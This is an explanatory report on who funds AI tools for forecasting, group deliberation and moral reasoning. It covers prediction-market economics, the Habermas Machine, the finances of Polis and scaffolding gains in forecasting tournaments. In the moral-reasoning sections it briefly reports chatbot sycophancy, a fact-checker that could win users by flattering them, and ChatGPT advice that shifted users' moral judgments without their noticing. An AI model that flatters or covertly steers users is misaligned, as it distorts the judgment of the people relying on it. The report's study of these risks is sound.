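All three results are what one would expect if the best AI systems and the best people were about equally good at questions that resolve within months. An AI won the Cup while professionals narrowly beat the bots in the summer comparison, but the two contests measure different things. The Cup compares individuals, and its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. The summer comparison sets a team of proven professionals against a team of bots, and combining forecasts usually cancels some individual errors. Luck also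 has a large influence on who wins the Cup, because it has hundreds of entrants and only about fifty questions. Its scoring may favour software as well, since a bot can check the news every hour for four months.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. A tie between AI and trained humans is consistent with their view, but also with steady improvement in AI that has only just reached the human level. Trading profits do not show which explanation is right, because a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes that no person has time to look for.

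AI is an exception, because both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. These mistakes may all come from misjudging a single trend, or the usual method of starting from past frequencies may work badly in a field that changes so fast.

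### Forecasts of what a policy would do

The market more readily funds forecasts of whether a government will act than forecasts of what will happen if it does. Suppose an exchange offers a contract that pays $1 if national emissions fall by a fifth by 2030, and cancels all trades if the government does not adopt a carbon tax next year. A trader studies the tax and concludes that, if it passes, there is a 60% chance emissions will fall that much. The contract costs 50 cents. If she buys 1,000 contracts for $500, she expects a profit of $100 if the tax passes. If the tax has a 10% chance of passing, her expected profit is only $10. She gets her $500 back if the tax fails, but in the meantime she can't use it for anything else.

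The matching contract, on emissions without the tax, has a 90% chance of staying in force, so it attracts much more research. Market prices would therefore reflect more information about the status quo than about the reform, especially if the reform is bold and unlikely to pass. Astral Codex Ten adds that exchanges find the refunds a nuisance and that sports betting attracts more customers.

Even a heavily traded conditional market can mislead a government about a policy's effect. A government might adopt a carbon tax only when voters have already begun to buy electric cars. Emissions would then be lower in the cases with the tax, even if the tax had no effect. Traders who want to make money should price in this correlation, since the contract pays on what happens regardless of the cause. An exchange cannot pay out on the effect of the tax alone, because nobody can observe it.

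AI forecasters can make conditional forecasts without a payout, and FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer them. An AI forecaster could estimate emissions with and without a tax while holding voters' habits fixed. Ten such background conditions, each either present or absent, produce 1,024 combinations. That is too many for a human team to work through, but an AI could cover them all at a higher cost. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

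In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new test. It also studies cause and effect using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, play on many times and compare the results with a forecaster's predictions. A game is much simpler than an economy, but it shows what would have happened under a different decision, which a ministry can never observe. Companies already sell conditional forecasts, but more work is needed to find out when to trust them. A ministry has little reason to buy them without evidence of accuracy, and if one company paid for a public test, every company that sells them would benefit.

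### A ten-year contract

Traders also avoid questions that take years to resolve, because a contract ties up their money until then. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if a city's flood damage over the next ten years exceeds a certain amount. The exchange charges no fees and pays no interest. A trader who has studied the river puts the chance at 60%, so the contract's expected payout is 60 cents. If the trader instead put the 50 cents in safe bonds paying 4% a year, it would grow to about 74 cents over the same ten years.

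If she buys 1,000 contracts for $500, she can expect $600 after ten years. The same $500 in bonds would grow to $740. She is right that the contract is too cheap, but she would expect to make $140 less by buying it than by buying the bonds. To match the bonds, she would have to pay 41 cents or less per contract.

She could also bet against the event by buying a "no" contract, which pays $1 if the damage stays below the limit. She puts that chance at 40%, so she would pay at most 27 cents. "No" contracts fall to that price only when "yes" contracts reach 73 cents. The table compares this with a contract that resolves in three months.

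| Trader who believes the chance is 60% | Three-month contract | Ten-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Most she would pay for "yes" | 59.4 cents | 40.5 cents |
| Most she would pay for "no" | 39.6 cents | 27.0 cents |
| "Yes" prices at which she does not trade | 59.4 to 60.4 cents | 40.5 to 73.0 cents |

An error of less than a cent in the three-month contract's price is enough to give the trader a reason to correct it. She would leave the ten-year contract's price alone anywhere from 41 to 73 cents. A city that reads the ten-year price as a probability could therefore be badly wrong about the flood, even if every trader is well informed.

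Even if other people came to agree with her, the price would rise slowly, because anyone who bought from her early would face the same problem for the remaining years. An exchange can help by paying interest on traders' stakes. At 4% a year, she would expect $840, an average return of about 5.3%. That is 1.3 percentage points more than the bonds, but she would have a 40% chance of losing her whole stake and keeping only the interest. A hedge fund can probably find better uses for its money and its analysts' time. It would also have to trust the exchange to still be operating in ten years, and Kalshi is only eight years old.

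A public funder could make up the difference, which on $1 million of stakes comes to $480,000 over ten years at 4% interest. Alternatively, the same money would buy 60,000 AI forecasts at $8 each. The funder would get answers immediately, but with little evidence that they were accurate. FutureSearch put the chance of halving colds by 2040 at 7%, Preseen put it at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but forecasters who read the same news and reason in the same way can make the same mistake. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead. He told Hindustan Times that AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test.

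### Rare disasters and published reasoning

Trading does a poor job of correcting the price of a contract on a rare disaster, even when the contract lasts only a year. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.1%, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 3 cents. A trader who knows the true chance could buy the opposite contract for 97 cents and almost certainly collect $1, a return of about 3%. Bonds paying 4% would earn her more, so she doesn't trade. On these assumptions, the price could reach 3.9 cents, nearly 40 times the true risk, before she had a reason to trade. For a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, a government that trusted the price would estimate the expected loss at $39 billion instead of $1 billion.

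The opposite error, a price that is too low, is cheaper to correct because the contract can return many times what it cost. But the buyer collects only if the disaster happens. She could still use her winnings after a large earthquake somewhere else, but after a nuclear war the exchange might not exist to pay her.

A good track record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. Over 1,000 independent questions, about one event would happen if each had a 0.1% chance, and about ten if each had a 1% chance. Almost no forecaster has answered that many questions of this kind, and the disasters that matter most are seldom independent. Insurers can use records of thousands of floods to price the risk, but nobody has a comparable record for engineered pandemics.

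Readers of a prediction market also get a price without an explanation. A trader who published her analysis before buying would give away her profit. Once she has bought, she gains if others agree with her, so she may publish the arguments for her position and omit those against it. A planning agency needs the arguments on both sides, because it has to defend its choice in public and may be able to remove the causes of the risk being forecast.

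AI forecasters are much better at explaining their estimates. FutureSearch's estimate about colds came with a list of obstacles, from the more than 200 viruses involved to the lack of routine monitoring, and cited 212 sources. Anyone can buy such an explanation for a few dollars and publish it, but a hedge fund or a company preparing for a new regulation would keep it secret. Even a public explanation may be ignored. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two of these systems about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause his own movement supports. They gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%, and he admits he decided the question was probably outside their competence.

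### What private money buys

Given this evidence, it is too broad to say that the market underfunds forecasting. Private companies have brought AI close to the level of the best human forecasters on short-term questions, and they sell the results for a few dollars. Anyone can read the prices on Kalshi for free without trading. Some of the spending doesn't benefit people who never trade, because it pays for the race Hirshleifer described, in which traders try to learn things before each other. But election odds and a cheap forecasting tool are useful to the public regardless of why they were produced.

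The market pays for forecasts that someone can trade on within months or keep from competitors. Hedge funds were the first to buy AI forecasts, and Mantic's corporate client wants to anticipate regulation. Nearly all of Kalshi's growth has been in subjects where people already bet or invest. Traders gain little from accuracy on contracts about policy effects, the distant future or rare disasters.

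Mantic's work for the British government is a partial exception, since a government can buy forecasts without trading on them. But the government may keep the forecasts confidential, in which case other countries and the public learn nothing from them. Demand for long-range forecasts is also weak, perhaps because nobody can yet show that they are accurate, or perhaps because officials would ignore even accurate ones, as the founder of Inkling Markets says his clients did.

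The two explanations call for different spending. If the obstacle is a lack of evidence, it would be most useful to fund a public test of conditional and long-range forecasts, which no trader needs and no single vendor has much reason to finance. Another general-purpose forecaster would add little, given that one man built a champion for a couple of thousand dollars. If officials would ignore even proven forecasts, a funder would do better to pay a ministry to try them on real decisions, alongside its usual advice, and publish the results.

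## Deliberation and moral reasoning: who builds the tools and who pays

Hedge funds pay for AI forecasters because they can profit from a forecast in private. Deliberation tools have no comparable customer, so their makers depend on donors, or on councils, ministries and companies that want to consult a group of people. Moral-reasoning tools have even fewer obvious buyers, since hardly any person or organisation budgets for thinking about ethics.

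### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to draft statements that a divided group might endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

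Most participants worked in groups of about five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion and the reasons for it, without seeing what the others wrote. A language model then drafted many possible group statements. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the top statements. Participants ranked them and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to draft new versions. Participants ranked those too, then chose between the original winner and the revised one. Each question took about 15 minutes.

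The counting rule matters because many drafts are nearly identical. Suppose three of five residents support a bypass, and the system drafts three similar statements in favour and one against. If each supporter votes for a different version, each version gets one vote, and the statement against wins with two. The Habermas Machine uses a rule that stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. One such rule, the Schulze method, starts by comparing the drafts two at a time. Each statement in favour beats the one against by three votes to two, so one of them wins. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system, this simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements that people endorsed.

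To compare the system with human mediators, one member of each of 75 groups also wrote a statement, after some training and with the promise of a generous bonus if the group preferred it. When the other members chose between the two statements, they picked the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still agreed more with the machine's after an adjustment for length. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the software is better than a professional. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not detectably fairer as summaries or better at including the minority's view.

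Criticism from participants improved the statements. In three rounds of data collection, people preferred the revised version 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers also compared revisions that the system produced with and without the criticisms. People ranked the ones produced with the criticisms higher. Groups also ended the process less divided than they began, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions.

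These results measure agreement, clarity and satisfaction, but not the quality of the group's decision. The designers chose not to assess whether participants' opinions were accurate, so a group that shares a false belief may receive a well-written statement of it. Participants also had little reason to lie, because no policy depended on the outcome. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later version of the essay, leaves open whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real. Someone who used the system often might learn to misstate her opinion to shift the final statement towards her side.

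*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views through discussion. This objection is weaker if the system drafts a statement of where the group agrees and disagrees. Such a statement would also help a council decide what to discuss next.

Later research has focused more on the participants than on the mediator. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel 2026), 1,173 Americans held 391 small-group discussions. Some of them first talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own opinions without steering them towards a conclusion. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a quality index than discussions without preparation, and 0.27 higher than discussions among people who had reflected alone. If the scores follow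 a bell curve, a typical discussion after the chatbot scored higher than about 62% of those without preparation. However quickly an AI mediator works, participants must still read, write and come back, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. That would save time, but people who send a representative may miss arguments that would have changed their minds.

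### Types of builder

A corporate laboratory with its own models and staff built the Habermas Machine. Most other builders have much less money and serve different clients.

| Type of builder | Examples | Main clients | Usual funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small non-profit projects | DeliberAIde, Frankly | Public bodies and charities | Grants |
| Established non-profits | Polis, Decidim | Public bodies and charities | Grants and some paid services |
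| Participation companies | Delib, Go Vocal | Public bodies and charities | Sales and sometimes loans |
| Companies with mixed clients | Remesh, Dembrane | Businesses and public bodies | Sales and venture capital |
| Opinion research firms | YouGov, Ipsos | Businesses | Sales |
| Corporate laboratories | Google Jigsaw, the Habermas Machine team | Public bodies and charities | Parent company |
| Government teams | i.AI in the UK, PDIS in Taiwan | Government | Taxes |

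Each kind of funding has a drawback. Grants can suit a democratic purpose, but a donor may lose interest before the tool has other income. The Knight Foundation gave $2 million to Cortico, a non-profit that builds a platform for listening to communities. Public research money lasts longer but often pays for a research project rather than the upkeep of a working tool. Venture capital comes in larger amounts but goes to companies that can grow quickly. Remesh, whose software gathers and analyses the views of large groups, has raised over $40 million. It raised an early $10 million round to target the market research industry, then worth $71 billion.

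Charities and campaigners often try a deliberation tool first, as the vTaiwan movement did with Polis, and governments may adopt it later. Companies occasionally use these tools to consult the public about their own rules, as Meta and Anthropic have. But governments still run most public participation through surveys and focus groups, which they buy from large established firms. A small supplier may have to pay its programmers for months while it waits for a contract. Free software avoids the licence fee, but a council without technical staff may have to hire a consultant to run it. In Germany, some civic technology groups have become companies partly because officials consider commercial suppliers more reliable than non-profits.

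### The finances of Polis

Polis is a widely used tool that runs on little money. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and finds statements with support across the groups. The Computational Democracy Project, a non-profit in Seattle, maintains the code, which anyone may use and modify. More than 600,000 people have taken part through its website. Public, academic and non-profit bodies can use the site for free, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Services*, and the organisation also offers training and advice.

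The figures below come from US tax data that Siviq, a website about non-profits, republishes. They are amounts received, not pledges.

| Year | Total income | Gifts and grants | Payments for services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $830,474 | $650,000 | $180,452 |
| 2022 | $400,169 | $400,000 | None |
| 2023 | $64,494 | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2024 | $2,383,071 | $2,372,555 | None |

The split for 2023 is unclear because the tax data list the same $63,998 as gifts in one place and as receipts for services in another. Either way, gifts provided at least 93% of the project's income over the four years. In 2023 it spent $536,510, more than eight times its income. It began 2024 with enough net assets for about five months of spending, received almost $2.4 million in gifts, and ended the year with enough for nearly four years. The public data omit the donors' names. Volunteers also contribute, but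 too little to replace paid staff. Cause IQ, another non-profit data site, reports over 125 hours of volunteer programming in 2022, about three weeks of full-time work for one person.

These accounts support the argument about capture share. Polis may be worth a great deal to a city that uses it, but the project receives none of that value unless the city buys advice or donates. The accounts also show that an open tool can survive on about half a million dollars a year, so one moderately wealthy donor could keep it running. CONSUL DEMOCRACY, which runs another participation platform, seeks corporate sponsors instead. Its €20,000 "Ambassador" package includes logo placement, conference tickets and training. About 25 such sponsors would cover Polis's annual spending, though they might expect the platform to avoid embarrassing them.

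Selling only to the organisers of formal deliberations would not bring in much more. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts over 1,000 such processes worldwide to date, including citizens' assemblies. If 1,000 organisers had each spent a generous $50,000 on software, sales would total $50 million over several decades, little more than Remesh alone has raised from investors. Cheaper tools might persuade more governments to hold assemblies, but organisers would still have to recruit participants and take up days of their time.

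### What a paying client wants

A supplier that depends on sales builds what its clients ask for. Go Vocal sells participation software to local governments, and the extras in its most expensive plan include links to mapping and business-reporting software, single sign-on, a feed for managers and automatic translation into up to ten languages. Translation may bring more residents into the discussion, but the other features mainly help officials run and report on the project and do little to help residents reason with one another.

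The June 2026 price book of Commonplace (2026), a British supplier, has separate price lists for government and for housing and development. It describes the top package as "ideal for statutory needs". A legal duty to consult gives suppliers dependable customers, but a client can fulfil the duty without learning anything. A property developer that consults the neighbours about its plans usually wants permission to build, so it has little reason to buy a tool that would help them find the best argument against those plans.

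Business clients give suppliers little reason to build tools for deliberation. A food company testing a new package wants to find out quickly what customers already think, in their own words. It gains nothing if they change one another's minds. A supplier that earns most of its money from such clients will have its programmers work on summaries and charts, and may never build a way for participants to answer one another's arguments.

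Cities can want the same thing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in Fort Collins, Colorado, AI analysis helped officials deal with over 4,000 long responses from residents about a land-use dispute. Without it, officials might have skimmed the responses or ignored most of them. But this analysis helps officials understand residents and doesn't help residents understand one another, so it does only part of what a deliberation tool does.

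The client can also influence the result through technical settings that few participants notice. Suppose five residents would rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and would all rate another 6. A system that maximises the average rating picks the first statement (7.4 against 6), despite one resident's strong opposition, while a system that protects the least satisfied person picks the second. DeepMind's researchers tried both rules in an earlier version of the Habermas Machine. A council that wants to announce broad support for its bypass has a reason to choose the average. If the resident who gave the 1 lives beside the planned road, whether the statement reflects her objection depends on which rule the council chooses.

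In 2020 the political theorist Nardine Alnemr warned that private suppliers may prefer to make deliberation enjoyable rather than give it political effect. This can happen even when suppliers act in good faith, because officials renew contracts after smooth projects with many participants. By the time anyone knows whether the resulting decision, such as building a bypass, was a good one, the official who signed the contract may have left.

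Deliberation tools therefore have buyers, but few of them pay for better collective judgement. This supports part of the claim that the tools are underfunded relative to their value. Supporting the rest would require evidence that groups using them make better decisions, which the experiments with the Habermas Machine and Revel's chatbot did not test. Suppliers have little reason to pay for such a test, but a funder could run a trial in which some towns use a tool before a real decision and similar towns follow their usual procedure.

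### Moral behaviour and moral reasoning

AI companies already pay to train models to behave acceptably, because bad behavior loses them sales and attracts lawsuits. This training may also make a model more sensible to consult about a moral problem, but it isn't designed to help users think more clearly.

Several well-known projects on machine ethics have aims other than helping people reason about moral questions. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released Delphi, a research prototype that tested whether a machine could learn common moral views. The laboratory trained it on about 1.7 million human moral judgements. A user typed in a situation and received a short verdict, such as "It's rude". Delphi gave no argument that the user could examine, and small changes of wording could reverse its verdict.

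OpenAI has given researchers at Duke University $1 million over three years, or about $333,000 a year, for a project on "making moral AI". The researchers planned to train algorithms to predict people's moral judgements in medicine, law and business. Members of the team have also suggested that such predictions could help people judge better, for example by showing a tired doctor what she would probably decide when rested. Because the project is on the border between training machines and helping people, counting the whole grant as funding for moral-reasoning tools would be generous.

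In 2024 the research group AI Impacts offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on how AI might automate wisdom and philosophy. The prizes funded writing about the tools rather than building one, so they belong with research under the rules for counting dedicated funding.

| Project | Amount | What the money paid for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grant to Duke University | $1 million over three years | Predicting human moral judgements |
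| AI Impacts essay competition, 2024 | $25,000 | Essays on automating wisdom and philosophy |

These two awards are only examples of funding in the field. University departments also pay philosophers who write about artificial moral advisers, and some grants for reasoning tools in general may support work on ethics, but it is hard to tell how much of that money goes to this work. Finnveden's contradiction finder could run on an existing general model, and a small team might build a first version for less than the Duke grant provides in a year.

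### Why moral reasoning has so few buyers

A council that plans a road may have a legal duty to consult residents, and a department and budget for doing so. Few organisations have anything similar for moral reasoning. A hospital ethics committee is a possible customer, but it mainly needs advice that fits the law and a record of how it reached a decision. A company's compliance department wants to know which rules apply. If a moral-reasoning tool produced an argument that selling a legal, profitable product was wrong, the employee who bought the tool would have to justify the purchase.

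Individuals care about acting well, and a modest number of them could support a small product. At $10 a month, 20,000 subscribers would bring in $2.4 million a year, about as much as the Computational Democracy Project received in its best year. But the tool would have to keep those subscribers while telling them things they might not want to hear, and the experiments on sycophancy suggest that many people prefer a chatbot that sides with them.

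Sellers of moral-reasoning tools also have no agreed way to show that their product works. The maker of a deliberation tool can at least report how many people on each side endorsed the final statement. A moral-reasoning tool could count the contradictions its users resolve, but people can resolve a contradiction in the wrong direction. The woman who thought distance irrelevant but felt she owed famine victims nothing could become consistent by giving money to famine relief or by deciding that she need not save a child drowning in front of her, and the tool would score the same either way.

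User ratings do not solve the problem. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with answers from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by a professional philosopher. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. A general chatbot can therefore already produce moral advice that people respect, but the ratings don't show that its advice was better, because the raters may have rewarded a pleasant tone or a conclusion they already shared.

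A buyer could accept a more limited test, such as whether users can state the best argument against their own position, have their facts right, and still stand by their conclusion a month later. Passing would not prove that the conclusion is correct, but a tool whose users failed all three checks would be a poor aid to thinking. The developer would still need to pay skilled people to grade the answers.

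### Whether anyone should pay for moral advice

Some people would consider the lack of a market fortunate. A company that sells moral advice earns more if customers return, so it has a reason to reassure them. Advertising would be worse, because a company that knows what a user feels guilty about could recommend a product that relieves the guilt. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that participants' answers to a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five shifted towards ChatGPT's advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Participants also underestimated how much it had influenced them. ChatGPT had argued for both sides on different occasions, so they might have received the opposite advice in another conversation.

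Philanthropic money removes the need to please customers, but donors have their own moral views. Some of the people who want these tools belong to effective altruism, a movement that encourages giving to distant strangers and protecting future generations. A tool could favour those conclusions without making any false claims, by pointing out some contradictions and ignoring others. Public money has a similar problem, because few citizens would want the party in power to choose their moral adviser. Even a fair tool might struggle to win trust. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter predicted that half the people it hoped to mobilise would see an AI tool as left-wing and the other half as right-wing, even if the tool was unbiased.

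The philosopher Alison Hills has a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly reliable adviser. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she argues that it matters whether people understand why an act is right, and that they do not gain this understanding by taking someone's word for it. A man who keeps a promise only because he is following advice from his phone has done the right thing without seeing why it is right. He may also be helpless when the advice is wrong or does not cover a new case.

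Hills's argument counts strongly against tools that give verdicts, as Delphi did, but much less against tools that ask questions. A tool that only points out a contradiction leaves the user to find her own reason for resolving it. Revel's chatbot worked somewhat like this, and participants who talked to it reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them and a deeper understanding of the opposing arguments. They were preparing for a group discussion, though, and self-reports are weak evidence that they reasoned better.

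People already ask general chatbots about quarrels, dying parents and whether to report a colleague, so they would still get commercial moral advice if funders refused to support specialized tools. The objections are more useful for deciding what to fund than whether to fund. Several competing tools with published instructions would be safer than one official adviser, because users and critics could compare which contradictions each tool points out and which it ignores.

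## How far general AI progress supplies these tools anyway

The strongest objection to special funding is that ordinary commercial models will soon overtake any specialised tool a charity pays for, so the charity might as well wait. Commercial models are improving at almost everything. Forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation draw on general abilities, such as finding and weighing evidence, that are also needed for the work companies pay for. People already take moral questions to general chatbots, which AI companies keep updating with better models.

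Supporters of funding accept much of this. In a podcast interview about her paper with Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob agreed that the next general model may surpass a specialised forecaster, but she did not think this would make the work pointless.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) concluded in *The Bitter Lesson*, from 70 years of AI research, that general methods which exploit computing power are the most effective by a large margin. Most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and researchers have far more of it after slightly more time than a typical project takes.

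Suppose a team spends two years writing rules that make a forecaster as accurate as one with four times the computing power. If the price of computing halves every year, rivals can buy four times as much for the same money by the time the team finishes. The rules then give the team no advantage unless they also make the larger system more accurate.

Metaculus's forecasting tournaments offer a rare test of how far general AI progress supplies these tools, because Metaculus enters simple bots of its own. Metaculus says each bot does one internet search, gives a general model a simple prompt and combines five of its forecasts. It also says one of these bots, which used OpenAI's o1, won the tournament in early 2025, when most competitors were using cheaper models. Another finished fourth in the third quarter of 2024 but second to last in the first quarter of 2025, as its rivals improved.

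The simple bots lost their advantage once most competitors had good models too. Metaculus (2026) surveyed 39 bot-makers after its autumn 2025 tournament and found that 34 used one of the most advanced models. The top five bots also had scaffolding, software around a model that directs its research or combines its answers. They beat bots without it by 5 to 11 points per question. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding was worth around nine months of general progress. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026, for the first time, none of the simple bots finished in the top ten.

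A lead of about nine months supports the objection if the developer then stops work. But a developer can put the same scaffolding around the next model, and Metaculus expects the gains from scaffolding and from better models to add up. Some scaffolding will probably stay useful longer than the rest. After the spring tournament, Metaculus advised bot-makers to work more on research features, such as web scraping, than on features that guide the model's reasoning. That advice makes sense if each new model reasons better without help but still has to find the evidence.

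These results show that specialised work can improve a forecaster, but not that such work needs a subsidy. In the autumn survey, the hours bot-makers reported working had almost no correlation with their scores, and some of the top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build.

The objection applies less well to moral reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) tested how models reason through ethical scenarios, then compared their scores with measures of user preference, general reasoning, mathematics and coding. None of these predicted the moral-reasoning scores well. The models averaged 85.1% for avoiding harmful outcomes but only 64.9% for the logic of their reasoning. One would expect this gap if companies train models to behave acceptably but have little reason to train them to reason well about ethics. But the comparison covered only advanced models, so it does not show how much they had improved on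 older ones.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models do better when researchers use better methods to draw out their abilities. Even some smaller models did well at tasks such as identifying morally relevant facts and weighing them. If that finding holds, general progress has already supplied much of the ability, but somebody still has to turn it into a tool. A funder would then have little reason to train a special model, but could pay a small team to build on an existing one.

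### Finnveden's tests for work that lasts

Finnveden's two rules are to avoid problems that more computing will solve and problems that industry has huge incentives to solve. They are a way of choosing work that the next model will not replace. He applies them to particular projects in his Forethought essay.

A forecaster that follows a fixed series of steps does badly on the first rule, because he expects future systems to move freely between kinds of evidence. A system that writes its own forecasting questions does well. One AI model writes questions about what tomorrow's newspaper will report, a second forecasts the answers, and a third scores the forecasts against the newspaper. As computing gets cheaper, the system can produce more training data at the same cost.

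Another of his projects would make it possible to test forecasters on the distant past. Developers would sort training text by date and train a model on it in that order, saving copies along the way that were trained only on text up to a given date. Sorting is difficult because people edit old web pages and may add information about later events. Developers must also decide on the order before a large training run begins, and they are unlikely to risk an expensive model without smaller trials, which a funder could pay for now.

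He also proposes experiments on which arguments and conversations with AI lead people towards the truth. These are urgent because people can't be made to forget events that have already happened, whereas researchers may later be able to train an AI model without recent information and test it on those events. To learn how well people answer questions that take three years to resolve, researchers have to start three years ahead.

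Finnveden wrote his list in 2024. Several start-ups now sell AI forecasts and have their own reasons to generate questions, so the question-generation project does worse on the second rule than it did then. The experiments on people still seem to pass, since any company could use published findings without paying for them.

Even work that a new model replaces may have some value. Finnveden notes that the people who did the work may be able to improve later models faster, and that an early demonstration could persuade governments or AI companies to invest. He is unsure how much a demonstration would add, because people may judge AI by their general impression of how clever it is.

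### Four ways to bring a tool forward

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect outside effort to speed up applications by weeks to years. In their Forethought paper, they describe four ways to do this. They leave out new learning algorithms, which are usually too general to favour one application.

First, a funder could improve data and evaluation, for example by paying for a collection of known mistakes in past decisions. Developers could use it to train a tool that warns officials about similar mistakes. A good test speeds up development because developers can train models against it automatically and compete for the top score. For forecasting, Vaintrob suggests collecting dated records of obscure events, such as developments in a small city. A model is less likely to have seen the outcomes of these events or to work them out from other news.

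Developers can also add scaffolding or improve a model with post-training (extra training after the main run). Vaintrob recalls a study from around 2023 by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, which found that such improvements could match the effect of a 5- to 30-fold increase in the computing used for the main run. A new general model may wipe out the gain, but a tool improved this way could still be valuable between model generations and help produce data for its successor.

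The third way is to persuade AI companies, governments or others with computing power to use more of it for these tools. In the illustrative budget, the policy tool received about one of the 100 units of computing, so moving a few more units to it would have made a large difference. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect such decisions to matter more as AI does more of the research, because a company will be able to change its research priorities by moving computing between projects.

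The last is to remove barriers outside the AI. Officials might need a simpler interface, stronger privacy or a supplier they trust. If leaders ignore accurate forecasts, as the founder of Inkling Markets says, a better model will not help until the organisation changes how it makes decisions. Vaintrob also suggests promising to pay the maker of any fact-checker that attracts enough users. A fact-checker could attract users by flattering them, so payment would also need to depend on a test of accuracy.

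The closest thing to a measurement of these speed-ups is Metaculus's estimate that good scaffolding provides a gain of around nine months. This falls within Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's range, but it comes from forecasting, where commercial incentives are fairly strong and results are easy to score. Nobody appears to have measured a similar gain for deliberation or moral reasoning.

### What an earlier tool is worth

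A subsidy can be worthwhile even if a general model later overtakes the tool. Suppose a funder spends $3 million to make a treaty-analysis tool available nine months before a general model can replace it, and the tool is worth $500,000 a month to the governments that use it. The subsidy produces $4.5 million of value. If the tool is only two months early, the subsidy produces $1 million and the funder should have waited.

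A few months may matter more when AI is changing quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that this horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

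Suppose the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every four months, and funding delivers a tool for verifying AI agreements twelve months sooner. Task length would double three times in those twelve months, an eightfold increase. If AI is limited to 16-hour jobs (two working days) when governments get the funded tool, it will be able to do 128-hour jobs (about three working weeks) by the time they would have gotten the tool without funding. The size of this increase depends heavily on the doubling time.

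| Doubling time | Doublings in twelve months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 times |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 17 times |

The last row uses METR's January estimate (2026) for the period since 2024. An older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days, and in March METR corrected an error in its measurements. A speed-up of one month is worth much less than one of a year, since task length would grow by only 19% in a month if it doubled every four months. Fast progress makes each month of lead worth more, but it also brings the next general model sooner, which may shorten the lead.

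The tasks behind these figures are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can check. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. In a note for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors writes that horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter. He estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

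Judging a treaty or helping a town reach agreement is even less like METR's tasks. None of those tasks requires the model to go back and forth with a person, which is most of what a deliberation tool does. AI agents also did worse on messier tasks, and when METR assessed their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. According to the note, some tasks whose results are hard to check are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

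AI could therefore do programming tasks eight times as long as before while its advice on treaties improved much less. If so, general progress would supply these tools more slowly than the objection assumes, while AI's ability to write software and attack computer systems grew at the faster rate. That would make Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's concern about the order in which capabilities arrive more pressing. But the tools would also be harder to build, and a grant might bring them forward by fewer months.

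### When AI does the development work

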